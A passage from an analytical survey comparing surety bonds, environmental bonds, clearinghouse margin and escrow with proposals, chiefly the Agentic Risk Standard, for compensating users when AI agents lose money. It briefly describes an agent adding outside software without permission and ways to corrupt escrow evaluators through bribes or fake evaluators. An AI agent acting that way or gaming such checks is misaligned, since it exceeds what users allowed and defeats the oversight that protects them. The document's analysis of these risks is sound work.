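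Boyd's account of pricing is a more serious problem for the worked example. If fees depend mainly on bankruptcy risk, a surety will pay more attention to the company's debts than to its safeguards. Some safeguards are easy to inspect, though. Shavell observed that insurers can reward a safety device more easily than good conduct, such as the proper training of a nuclear plant's operators. A surety could similarly confirm that an agent cannot send more than $5,000 without an employee's approval, but would find it much harder to check whether the employee reads the requests.

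### Environmental bonds

Environmental economists have considered what to do when nobody knows the risk. They started from the refundable deposit, like the one on a bottle. In 1971 Robert Solow proposed charging users of a potentially harmful material the social cost of disposing of it in the most harmful way possible. *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) extended the idea to activities without precedent, which involve uncertainty in Knight's sense.

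In Perrings's scheme, a firm posts a bond with the environmental authority before it starts an activity. The authority bases the bond on the expected damage for the familiar parts of the activity and on the worst loss that people would find believable for the new parts, without assigning that loss a probability. It revises the amount as evidence arrives.

These revisions give the firm a reason to investigate its own risks. Suppose the bond is $100 million in cash and the interest rate is 5%. The firm gives up $5 million a year in interest, which the authority can spend on research. If a study would persuade the authority to reduce the bond to $60 million, the firm would save $2 million a year and should be willing to pay up to that much for the study, even if the saving lasted only a year. If the bond would make the project unprofitable, the firm has to do more research first or abandon the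 project. Costanza and Perrings argued for flexible bonds in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* because they thought existing regulation provoked legal battles, intruded on firms' inner workings and suppressed innovation.

This version of the bond comes closest to fitting a new AI model, because it does not require a record of past failures. But, as Perrings recognised, research paid for by the firm will tend to play down the danger. An AI developer whose bond depended on its own safety tests would be tempted to do the same. Someone would also have to decide which AI disasters are believable, and experts disagree widely about that. If the bond had to cover a believable loss of $10 billion, it would cost the developer $500 million a year at 5% interest.

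*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) drew on research into bonds that workers might post as a guarantee against shirking, and discussed moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. In employment, a dishonest employer could keep the money by accusing an honest worker, many workers have no savings to post, and courts are reluctant to enforce penalties far larger than the loss. AI bonds could have the same problems. A customer might report a correct transfer as a mistake to collect the bond, a start-up might not have the cash to post one, and a court might not let a customer keep a $1 million deposit because of a $10,000 error.

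Many environmental bonds have been too small or poorly secured. American coal companies must guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, put these guarantees at about $10.2 billion in 2017. Sureties backed 76% of the total and collateral another 12%, according to Courthouse News. The remaining 12% were self-bonds, backed only by the coal company's own finances.

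A self-bond adds no money to what the company already owes, and it is worth least when the company fails. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $3.86 billion of self-bonds, of which $2.4 billion were the responsibility of companies then in bankruptcy. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing the practice. Savage (2022) told a US House committee that many states had since done so, but that some let existing self-bonds continue. Savage also described regulators who didn't fully enforce the rules for fear of pushing coal companies into insolvency. A regulator that wanted to raise a struggling AI company's bond after an accident would also have to weigh the need for a larger bond against the risk of making the company insolvent.

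Oil and gas regulators have often accepted blanket bonds, which cover many wells for much less than the cost of sealing them all. By 2001, according to Boyd, American states had spent about $70 million sealing some 13,000 abandoned wells, and an estimated 57,000 remained. Bond levels also change with politics. In June 2026 the US Interior Department proposed to reverse the Biden administration's increase in bonds for drilling on public land (Stevenson 2026, *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*). Critics said the proposals would make it easier for companies to leave taxpayers with the cost of cleaning up old wells (Llanes 2026, *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease*).

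Boyd nevertheless defended the bonding rules, concluding that they had significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery. The numbers of abandoned wells and mines show how much the bonds failed to cover, but not how many more sites companies would have abandoned without any bonds.

### California's rule for autonomous vehicles

California has applied a rule of this kind to one type of AI, autonomous vehicles, since 2014. Before a company tests them on the state's public roads, it must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond* (2014), the surety pays if the manufacturer fails to pay a final court judgment for injury, death or property damage from an accident involving one of its vehicles. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives companies the same choice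 when they move from testing to commercial use. The state kept the requirement when it completed new rules in April 2026, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech.

The bond guarantees much less than a builder's bond does. It does not guarantee how well the car will drive, and an injured person must win in court before the surety owes anything. The regulation also requires the same $5 million whether a company tests one car or 1,000, so a company with 1,000 cars may have only $5,000 of guaranteed money per car. The requirement adds almost nothing to what a company with billions in assets already stands to lose, and such a company can insure itself, much as a coal company can self-bond. The rule most helps people injured by the cars of a start-up with little money.

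The permit system puts more direct pressure on companies to be careful. Under the 2026 rules, a company must submit a safety case, a document that uses evidence to explain why its vehicle is safe. Before offering a driverless commercial service, it must complete at least 100,000 test miles with a light vehicle or 1 million with a heavy one. To make any of seven specified changes, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation, it needs a modified permit and more testing. A surety for other kinds of AI would need a similar right to reassess a system after each major change.

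### Guarantees of a model's accuracy

Some AI companies make a promise closer to the builder's, that a model will reach a stated level of accuracy. If the model falls short, the company pays its customer and an insurer reimburses the company. Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018 and now calls it aiSure. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic together offer up to €15 million in cover. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples of possible targets: valuing a property within 10% of its final sale price, finding 95% of defects in factory inspections, and identifying at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

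To the customer, this arrangement resembles a performance bond, because a third party's money backs a measurable promise. It is still insurance, because the insurer does not bill the AI company after paying a claim. The AI company therefore has less to lose from a poor model than a bonded builder has from a poor bridge.

The underwriter needs past data that compare the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank faces 1,000 attempted frauds a month, and the AI company owes money for any month in which its detector misses more than 20. If the detector catches 99% of frauds, and each miss is independent of the others, it will fail the target less than once in 50 years on average. If it catches 98%, it will fail in about 44% of months by chance alone. An underwriter with good data can tell these two detectors apart before setting a price. The calculation no longer holds if criminals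 find a new trick that the detector always misses. Because the target counts frauds rather than money lost, a detector can also meet it while missing the largest thefts.

In the United States, regulators may treat a developer as an insurer if it offers such a guarantee without one. Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025), in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees*, explain that courts look at a contract's main purpose and at how much control the seller has over the risk. If the guarantee counts as insurance, the seller needs a licence. The two lawyers advise sellers to exclude events beyond their control, to state whether retraining the model resets the cover, and to keep the limits of the guarantee close to the price of the product. A guarantee of that size would do little for the user whose agent charged a few dollars and lost $10,000.

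### A bridge and a general-purpose model

A bridge has a specification and a completion date. Engineers can compare the finished structure with the drawings, and the surety's obligation ends once the owner has accepted the bridge and any warranty has expired. A foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many companies build their own products, has no such specification or completion date. Its developer cannot list everything people will use it for, so nobody can define in advance which outputs would count as default. Developers keep revising the model and customers keep finding new uses for it, so a surety would have to keep its capital committed for as long as anyone used the model.

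The surety would also be unable to have someone else finish the job. A competent builder can complete a half-built bridge from the drawings. If a developer goes bankrupt or withdraws a faulty model, its customers can switch to a rival's, but that model will behave differently, so they will have to adapt and retest their products. If the first model has already leaked medical records or given dangerous advice, the surety can only pay for the damage.

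Recovering that money would be difficult. A surety can claim a failed builder's machinery, land and unpaid customer invoices. An AI developer's most valuable asset may be the model, and a defect serious enough to trigger the bond would also reduce the model's market value.

A bond suits a single task such as the currency exchange better, and almost any bank can complete the exchange if the agent fails. But no surety can afford to examine a company's accounts for a share of a fee of a few dollars. It would have to vet the deployer once and guarantee thousands of tasks under one bond. Like a blanket bond on oil wells, that guarantee would be too small if many of the tasks failed together. Hua and colleagues propose that the deployer instead post collateral for each task, much as a futures trader posts margin for each position.

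## Margin requirements and clearinghouses

In a futures contract, two traders agree today on the price of something they will exchange later. If the market price moves a long way before then, the losing side may be unable to pay. A clearinghouse protects the other trader from that loss, using money it collects before and during the trade.

### From trade to close-out

Once two traders agree on a price, the clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones. It buys from the seller and sells to the buyer, so neither trader needs to investigate the other. Most traders reach the clearinghouse through a member, usually a bank or broker, which is responsible for its customers' payments.

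A single counterparty also allows netting. A firm that buys 100 units from one trader and sells 100 to another has no position left with the clearinghouse. Without netting, it would hold two open contracts and could lose money if either trader failed.

The clearinghouse takes initial margin from both sides at the start. It then revalues every position at the market price, collects variation margin from traders who have lost money since the last valuation, and pays those who have gained. The American rules for securities clearinghouses, in eCFR's *Standards for clearing agencies*, require it to do this at least daily and to be able to demand more margin during the day. Initial margin therefore only has to cover, with at least 99% confidence, the possible loss between the last collection and the close-out, rather than everything a position could lose over its life.

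When a trader misses a payment, the clearinghouse closes out the position by selling it, often at an auction among its members. If the defaulter's margin doesn't cover the loss, the remainder usually falls first on the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, then on some of the clearinghouse's capital, and then on the other members' contributions. American rules require a clearinghouse to hold enough money, paid in advance, to survive the default of the member whose failure would cost it the most in "extreme but plausible market conditions". A clearinghouse that is systemically important in several countries, or that handles more complex risks, must hold enough to survive the two costliest defaults together.

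Suppose a trader buys 100 units at $50 and posts $500 of initial margin. The price falls to $46, and the clearinghouse calls for the $400 the trader has lost. The trader does not pay, but the clearinghouse still owes $400 to the seller. By the time it closes the position, the price is $44 and the total loss is $600. The margin covers $500, and the remaining $100 passes to the next layers. If the trader had paid the $400 and defaulted on the following call, the margin would have had to cover only the last $200.

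### When margin falls short

*Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) compares a large default that caused no losses with a much smaller one that did. A CCP, or central counterparty, is a clearinghouse. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion at a London clearinghouse. Unwinding them used about a third of Lehman's margin, and neither the clearinghouse nor its members lost anything.

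In 2018 a single Norwegian electricity trader, Einar Aas, caused large losses at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. He had bet that German and Nordic power prices would converge. On September 10 the gap between them widened by 17 times the recent average, according to *Deconstructing Default*, from the futures industry's trade association, FIA. Aas could not meet the margin call in full, and the auction of his portfolio left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral. Nasdaq's own capital paid the first €7 million. The other members paid the remaining €107 million through the default fund, which they had refilled by September 17.

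The margin had been too low because Nasdaq based it on the largest two-day price moves of the previous year, then halved it, assuming that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. Nasdaq also required no extra margin for the size of the position, although Aas held a large part of a shrinking market and would be hard to replace as a buyer.

The default fund was large enough partly because of good timing. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reported that the fund held only €74 million in March, before Nasdaq raised it to €133 million in June and €166 million in September. At the March level, about €33 million of the loss would have reached two further layers described by BIS, more of Nasdaq's capital and a general fund shared by all its services. Reuters therefore went too far in concluding that the buffers could not have covered the loss with the March fund.

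Clearinghouses rarely fail outright. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three failures in the previous 50 years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. Each followed weeks of unusually high volatility and was triggered by members failing to meet margin calls.

In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to above $100,000 a tonne. The exchange rejected that price, suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. It later argued in court that margin calls at those prices would have come to almost $20 billion and pushed several members into default. Firms that had sold nickel near the top lost their profits and sued, but the High Court in London ruled in 2023 that the exchange had acted lawfully. Even for a metal with a global market, the daily price used to set margin can become a matter of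 judgment.

Margin can also make a crisis worse. When prices fall, traders may have to sell assets to meet margin calls, which lowers prices further and leads to more calls. A later review by the Basel Committee and two other international bodies found that clearinghouses' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020, as the pandemic reached financial markets. The increase shows that margin drains cash when cash is scarce, but it doesn't show how much further prices fell as a result.

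### Collateral that rises with an agent's permissions

Several recent proposals for AI borrow terms from clearing, sometimes loosely. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes "clearinghouses" that would issue credentials to agents, stop them from manipulating one another and offer recourse after misconduct. Such a body would resemble a licensing authority more than a counterparty.

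*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a protocol from the company where both authors work, is a closer match to risk-based margin. Before an agent starts a task, the protocol computes a risk score from six factors, including how much the agent is allowed to do, how much money is at stake, how hard its actions would be to undo, and its past record. The score places the task in one of four bands, which range from no collateral to full collateral with a human reviewer and delayed payment. If the risk changes during the task, the parties can pause it and recalculate the collateral, much like a margin call.

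In the paper's main example, a company pays an agent $1,500 to fix a payment bug, and the agent's provider posts $500. The agent fixes the bug but adds outside software without permission. The protocol releases $1,300 of the fee, keeps $200 for the cost of removing the software, and holds the $500 until a 24-hour appeal period ends.

RAILS would determine how much collateral an agent's provider forfeits, but other institutions would hold the money and run any default fund. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan report that its scoring and its decisions about completed work are in use, while margin and forfeiture exist only as a specification. They acknowledge that their formal guarantee does not show that the margin would cover the losses.

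It is also much harder to tell when an AI agent has defaulted than in a futures market, where everyone can see that a payment has not arrived. Suppose an agent told to buy a 100-watt laptop charger buys a 65-watt one. The payment is valid and the shop delivers what the agent ordered, so someone has to compare the charger with the original request to find the mistake. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine language models as judges on 180 synthetic cases. When the only evidence was the agent's own report, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four that approved none of it also rejected at least half of the legitimate work. RAILS avoids false approvals by ignoring evidence weaker than the contract requires, but this leaves some cases undecided.

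Other proposals use a deposit that stays fixed once the task begins. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that an agent post a bond before it takes on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the agent posts a stake, and a customer who disputes the work must post a matching one, to discourage false complaints. A panel of human experts or AI agents settles any dispute that software cannot. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would limit an agent's budget based on its robustness in testing, and suggests that downgraded agents could forfeit deposits of computing time. It leaves the details of enforcement to future work.

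*TokenBank* (2026) comes closest to the margin system of a futures market. It applies to contracts for AI services whose value can change after signing. Both parties post initial margin, and the amount they need afterwards is

required margin = |V| + m × N

where V is the contract's current value, N is its face value, and m is a fixed percentage. Take a $10,000 contract on which each party has posted $1,000, with m at 5%. If the contract's value moves from zero to $800, each party needs $1,300 and receives a call for $300. A futures clearinghouse would collect the change in value only from the losing side.

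This is real margining, but it protects against a party being unable to pay. The formula takes the contract's value as given, and a clearinghouse could not use it to estimate how likely an agent was to misdirect a customer's money.

### Shared funds and capital rules

Proposals for pooled money are at an earlier stage. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined Agentverse, a platform where AI agents find and pay one another, and found that it had no lending, insurance or price discovery. The paper rated the lack of risk pooling for agents a low-severity gap.

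*AgentBank* (2026) proposes a shared reserve for agents' payments, run by software on a blockchain. The reserve keeps cash ready for agents to spend, so it is closer to a bank's reserve than to a default fund, but the paper's analysis of who bears a loss applies to both. Suppose ten depositors have each put $100 into a pool, and the pool loses $300. If it continues to repay everyone in full, the first seven to withdraw get $100 each and the last three get nothing, so everyone has a reason to withdraw at the first rumour of a loss. If it instead spreads the loss equally and pays each depositor $70, nobody gains by withdrawing early. The pool can do this only after someone discovers the loss, and an agent's mistake might take months to appear.

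A default fund for AI would also need members willing to pay for one another's failures. Nasdaq's members paid €107 million to cover the default of a trader whose margin they had not set. AI deployers would run the same risk, and one defect could affect many of them at once if they relied on the same model.

Capital requirements avoid that problem because each firm covers itself. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and more of it for riskier loans, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts these rules, known as Basel III, to models that AI developers use internally. The system first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

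compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training. A and R, each between 0 and 1, measure the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models. If C is 100, A is 0.5 and R is 0.1, their product is 5. If the developer connects the model to more systems and R rises to 0.4, the product rises to 20 and the developer needs a larger "buffer".

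This buffer consists of more testing, independent audits, restrictions on the tools a model can use, and limits on how fast the developer deploys it. These might prevent an accident, but the buffer contains no money, so unlike a bank's capital it could not compensate anyone afterwards. Mehta also warns that developers would have reason to manipulate the metrics, as banks have done with their own estimates of risk. The system is a proposal, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

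Requiring developers to hold actual capital would make the most sense if they were judgment-proof. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are, at least in the traditional sense. A capital rule would therefore matter mainly for start-ups and small deployers.

### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading when prices move too fast. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that markets of AI agents may need a similar safeguard. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Agents that negotiate and pay one another faster than people can follow might produce the same kind of cascade. Software overseers would freeze a malfunctioning agent or quarantine a suspicious transaction, and refer the hardest cases to people.

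In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues describe responses that increase in severity. If transactions between agents rose suddenly, or one group captured an unusual share of resources, the system might charge more for each transaction or limit how often certain agents could act. In an emergency, it would pause all non-essential activity. Both papers are proposals, and the earlier one calls for small pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

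Circuit breakers are easier to apply to AI than margin requirements because nobody has to price an agent's risk. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a false alarm would stop useful work. A halt can also determine who bears a loss, as it did in the nickel case, particularly if the operator cancels transactions that people had treated as final.

### Looking for a daily price

Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of the daily prices used to calculate margin calls, because no market continuously reprices the risk a developer poses.

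The obvious substitutes for a market price of AI risk are poor. An insurance premium is one underwriter's estimate and usually stays fixed for a year. A developer's share price changes daily, but it reflects sales and interest rates as well as the safety of any one model. People could trade contracts that pay out after an AI accident, but few might do so, and a trader could profit by causing the accident.

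For a narrow task, a clearinghouse could use the failure rate in daily tests. Suppose an agent misdirects one transfer in 1,000, and an update doubles that rate. With 1,000 test transfers a day, the clearinghouse would expect one failure before the update and two after it. But the old agent would fail at least twice on about 26% of days, and the new one would fail no more than once on about 41%, so one day's results would be weak evidence of whether the rate had changed. With 100,000 tests a day, the clearinghouse would expect 100 failures before the update and 200 after it, and could easily detect the change, at least for failures that the tests can reproduce.

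Even a perfectly accurate daily failure rate could not replace a market price. If the rate rose, the clearinghouse could demand more collateral before allowing further transfers, but variation margin works by collecting losses as they build up. The trader in the worked example lost $400 before losing $600, which gave the clearinghouse a chance to act. An agent that sends $10,000 to the wrong account causes the full loss in one step, so the initial deposit has to cover all of it.

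An AI agent that trades is the exception. If it buys futures through a clearinghouse member, the position has a daily price, like any other, and the ordinary margin rules apply whether a person or a program placed the order.

### Closing out an irreversible action

Closing out a futures position stops the loss from growing. Switching off an AI agent prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken, and may add to the damage if, for example, the agent is halfway through moving a company's database.

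The comparison holds better for some of an agent's actions than for others. If an agent buys the wrong currency, its deployer can sell the currency within minutes and measure the loss exactly. A company can often reverse a faulty change to its software, although it may have lost sales in the meantime. A payment to a stranger's account may be recoverable if the bank acts quickly. If the agent has published patients' medical records, no later transaction can make them private again, and nobody can say that day what the harm will cost.

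Delaying the action could avoid this problem. A bank could hold the $10,000 transfer for an hour while another system checked the account number, and the agent's deployer would forfeit only its fee if the check failed. For actions that cannot wait, the deployer would have to post full collateral. At 5% interest, tying up $10,000 for a day costs about $1.37, which a fee of a few dollars might cover. If customers had 30 days to report a mistake, the cost would be about $41, far more than the fee. A short deadline would make the service affordable, but customers would bear any loss they noticed too late.

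## The Agentic Risk Standard: escrow, collateral and underwriting for AI agents

Full collateral protects the user of an AI agent, but it can tie up far more of the deployer's money than a small fee justifies. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, has the deployer post part of the sum at risk and an underwriter guarantee the rest for a premium. The deployer's fee stays in escrow until someone has checked the work. The standard is the fullest attempt so far to combine the arrangements that builders, professionals and traders use. It governs only payments, so it works the same way whichever model runs the agent.

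### One job from agreement to claim

Hua and colleagues describe a user, Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. Andy's AI assistant sends the request to a deployer's agent and offers a 50-cent fee. The agent asks for $2, and the assistant accepts. The final agreement states the task, the deadline, the fee and the test for success. Software computes a hash of the agreement, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Both sides sign the hash, and every later step must include a reference to it.

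The standard then handles the two sums separately. The $2 fee goes into escrow. Escrow cannot protect the $10 of entrusted funds, because the agent needs that money to make the exchange, so the agent asks an underwriter to cover it. The underwriter agrees for a premium of 20 cents, provided the deployer posts $1 of collateral. Andy has to approve the premium personally. The $10 moves only when both the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have signed.

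The agent makes the exchange through a bank and submits the receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement. If the exchange is correct, the deployer receives its $2 fee and gets its $1 collateral back. If the agent has lost all $10 in a way that the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and files a claim. The deployer's collateral pays the first $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9, so Andy loses only the 20-cent premium. A surety would then bill the deployer for the $9, but the standard doesn't give its underwriter that right, so the deployer risks only its fee and collateral.

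Cover is optional. If Andy declines the premium, or the deployer refuses to post collateral, the job can continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. But Andy pays the premium before the deployer decides about the collateral, and the premium can be refunded only if the job is cancelled, so a user who went ahead after a refusal could have paid for cover that does not exist. The formula for whether cover is in force checks for the underwriter's approval and the premium, but not for the collateral. Under another rule, when a person deals with the deployer directly, either that person or the underwriter can authorise the release. Read literally, this lets the underwriter release the user's money without the user's approval. Better drafting could fix all of these faults.

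### Escrow for the fee

Escrow is the most established part of the standard. It addresses a weakness of x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase, in which an agent pays before it receives the result. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tested x402 and found that payment in advance stopped buyers from getting work without paying, but could leave them with no service after they had paid. *TessPay* (2026) instead proposes locking the buyer's money until the seller proves that the work is done.

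Virtuals, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, already uses escrow. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), every job under its Agent Commerce Protocol settles through one shared escrow contract, a blockchain program that holds the money. The contract deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator before it pays the seller. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) adapts escrow to purchases with later delivery, such as travel. It sets separate deadlines for issuing the ticket and refunding the buyer, so that the seller never issues a ticket while the buyer can still take the money back.

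Escrow is enough when the fee is all the user can lose, as when an agent makes a set of slides. Hua and colleagues put tax filing in the same group, although their introduction lists penalties and audits among the possible results of a faulty return. A taxpayer with a $2,000 penalty would get back only the agent's fee. The standard currently covers money that a user hands over, but not the harm that an agent's work may cause later.

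### Pricing the entrusted funds

The underwriter needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to lose the money. Let p be the true probability of a covered failure. The underwriter overlooks a share fn of the failures (false negatives) and wrongly expects failure in a share fp of the good jobs (false positives). Its estimate is

q = p(1 − fn) + (1 − p)fp

Suppose p is 10%, fn is 20% and fp is 5%. Then q is 8% plus 4.5%, or 12.5%. The underwriter misses a fifth of the failures and still overestimates the risk, because good jobs are so much more common that even a low rate of false alarms among them produces more false alarms (4.5% of all jobs) than missed failures (2%).

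The estimate determines the collateral D that the deployer must post for a job with entrusted funds M:

D = M / (1 + exp(−s(q − m)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The deployer posts half of M when the estimated risk equals m, and s sets how steeply the requirement rises around that point. The premium then covers what the collateral does not:

premium = q × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

λ is the loading, as in ordinary insurance. With M = $100, q = 0.10, m = 0.2, s = 10 and λ = 0.3, the deployer posts about $26.90, which leaves $73.10 for the underwriter to cover. The fair premium is a tenth of that, $7.31, and the loading raises it to about $9.50. The table varies only the estimated risk.

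| Estimated risk of failure | Deployer's collateral | User's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12.03 | $0.11 |
| 10% | $26.89 | $9.50 |
| 20% | $50.00 | $13.00 |
| 30% | $73.11 | $10.49 |
| 50% | $95.26 | $3.08 |

The premium falls once the risk exceeds 20%, because the collateral grows faster than the risk. Insuring an agent that fails half the time costs the user less than insuring one that fails a tenth of the time. The premium is therefore a poor guide to an agent's quality unless the user also sees the collateral.

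The first row shows a different problem, because a deployer whose agent fails once in 1,000 jobs must lock up $12 against an expected loss of 10 cents. Hua and colleagues write that low-risk jobs need almost no collateral, but that is true only if the curve is steeper. With s = 50, the same deployer would post about half a cent.

### The simulation

Hua and colleagues tested these rules on 5,000 simulated jobs. The median amount entrusted was about $55, but a few much larger jobs raised the mean to about $112. Each job had its own failure rate, averaging 15%.

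In the simulation, users estimate the failure rate from 100 of the deployer's past jobs, with some error added for imperfect memory. They buy cover if their expected loss, adjusted for their attitude to risk, is larger than the premium. The deployer then posts the required collateral or refuses, and more deployers refuse when the requirement is higher. After a refusal, half the users go ahead without cover and the rest abandon the job.

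When the underwriter estimated every risk perfectly and charged zero loading, take-up was 44.6% and users' losses fell by 61%. At a loading of 1, which doubles the fair premium, take-up was 12.6% and users' losses fell by 24%. The underwriter lost $1,412 at zero loading, but made a profit of $3,419 at a loading of 0.1 and $9,431 at 0.6, its best result. Hua and colleagues also varied the underwriter's errors. When it missed all the risk and raised no false alarms, take-up was 82% and it lost $67,483.

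They say they did not try to match real failure rates. The 15% average is very high for a service that handles money, because the service would lose the customer's funds on about one job in seven. The simulation can show which way the results move when the loading rises, but its percentages are not forecasts for a real market.

Hua and colleagues also conclude too much from some of their results. Underwriters do need a positive loading, but the $1,412 loss they cite as proof is not evidence of it. With perfect estimates and no loading, an underwriter charges exactly what it expects to pay on each job, so on average it breaks even. If the covered jobs were typical of the 5,000 and deployers posted collateral on the curve in the worked example, the final balance would have a standard deviation of about $2,000, so a loss of $1,412 in one run could easily be chance. On the same assumptions, a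 loading of 0.1 would account for at most about $1,700 of the $4,831 improvement in the balance.

The simpler explanation for the $67,483 loss is that the underwriter charged nothing for cover. It missed all the risk, so it estimated q at zero, and the formula then set the premium at zero.

The 61% fall in users' losses leaves out the premiums they paid. In the worked example, a user without cover expects to lose $10. With cover, the simulation would count that loss as gone, although the user paid a $9.50 premium and was only 50 cents better off on average. At zero loading, the user would be $2.69 better off, which is exactly what the deployer can expect to forfeit in collateral. The user may well think it worth paying $9.50 to avoid losing $100 at once, but premiums offset most of the 61% reduction.

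Hua and colleagues also report that the standard makes failures rarer, but their figures do not agree. In the runs that varied the loading, failures fell by 12% to 23%. In the runs that varied the underwriter's errors, they give about 19% as the highest reduction, then report 40% to 42% at other settings in the next sentence. Whichever figure is right, failures became rarer only because people abandoned risky jobs, since collateral never changes a job's failure rate in the simulation. Even if 30% of those jobs would have failed, the other 70% would have succeeded, and none of the reported measures includes that lost work.

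The simulation also treats failures as independent. An underwriter that covered 1,000 jobs like the worked example would collect about $9,500 in premiums and expect to pay out $7,300. If one faulty update made every job fail, the underwriter would owe $73,100. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a related problem in a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 on an order, and the company's limit on total exposure was $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, checks on individual orders approved every purchase, and exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents it reached 48 times the limit, mostly because 20 times as many agents shared the same $250,000. Keeping a running total across all the agents held exposure within the limit in all 300 runs. The Agentic Risk Standard approves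 one job at a time and has no such total, so each underwriter would have to keep its own.

### Who decides that a job has failed

Every payment under the standard depends on the evaluator. Andy's exchange is easy to judge because the bank's receipt shows the amount, the account and the time. A research report is much harder to judge, but the evaluator still decides who gets the fee.

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes how someone might corrupt the evaluator in an escrow system like Virtuals'. A deployer could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. An attacker could register many fake evaluators, hoping the system would pick one, or insert a malicious one just before the blockchain recorded the assignment. These are possible attacks, not reported cases of fraud. A deposit from the evaluator would make them costly, but the Agentic Risk Standard does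 not require one.

Software can replace the evaluator when the test for success is precise. In the trials in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, objective checks blocked all 12 invalid payments from an escrow contract. But a correct check is of little use if the platform's operator never runs it. When sellers could start the check themselves, they were paid for all 64 pieces of satisfactory work even though the operator did not respond.

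*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how far such checks reach. (Cheng Hua led this work, and Wenyue Hua led the Agentic Risk Standard.) In their system, a deployer makes promises that software can test, such as never emailing anyone outside a list, and puts down a deposit. The system records each action the agent takes through its tools and sends the user a signed code that would expose any later change to the log. A user who suspects a broken promise posts a small bond and files a claim, and an independent verifier tests the promise against the log. If the deployer does not produce a matching log within three days, the user wins the claim.

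The software detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 test runs that contained one, and raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without one. When the researchers had agents record more information, such as the user's consent, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. But most of the 709 runs were successful attacks from a security benchmark, and the researchers had written promises with those attacks in mind, including one that banned a specific phishing link. The software caught 93% of those attacks. In simulated customer service, where agents broke ordinary company rules, it detected 18% of the runs with a violation using the original records and 60% using the fuller ones, which would still have left two in five of those runs without a payment.

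Deployers would sometimes have to pay when their agent had done nothing wrong. In one test, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address. The software reported a violation because the address was in the conversation but not on the approved list. A dishonest deployer could also break its own promise in a session it controlled, then claim back its deposit before real users could claim it.

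In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) limit their scheme to repairable or measurable damage, such as deleted database rows. They exclude irreversible transfers, so the scheme would not cover Andy's $10. In their simulated tests, it cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and automatic recovery alone, but an ordinary escrow account controlled by one company did equally well. They argue for using a blockchain because no single company can then refuse to pay, which matters only to parties who do not trust the company holding the money.

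### Reception and the missing risk model

Wenyue Hua told Fortune that under the standard "user protection is deterministic, not probabilistic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). The payout rule is deterministic, but a user collects only if the evaluator recognises the failure and the underwriter still has the money, and neither is certain.

Three authors have a commercial stake in the standard. One works at Virtuals, and two, including the company's founder, Chandler Fang, work at t54 Labs, which sells identity checks and risk screening for agents' payments. The Block's *Ripple, Franklin Templeton join $5 million seed round* (2026) lists Virtuals' investment arm among t54's backers. Crowdfund Insider's *t54’s Building The Trust Layer For Agentic Commerce* reports that Fang has promised customers t54 will cover transactions that go wrong,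 saying "we will honour it for you". None of this affects the formulas, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want a test by people with no commercial stake in the standard.

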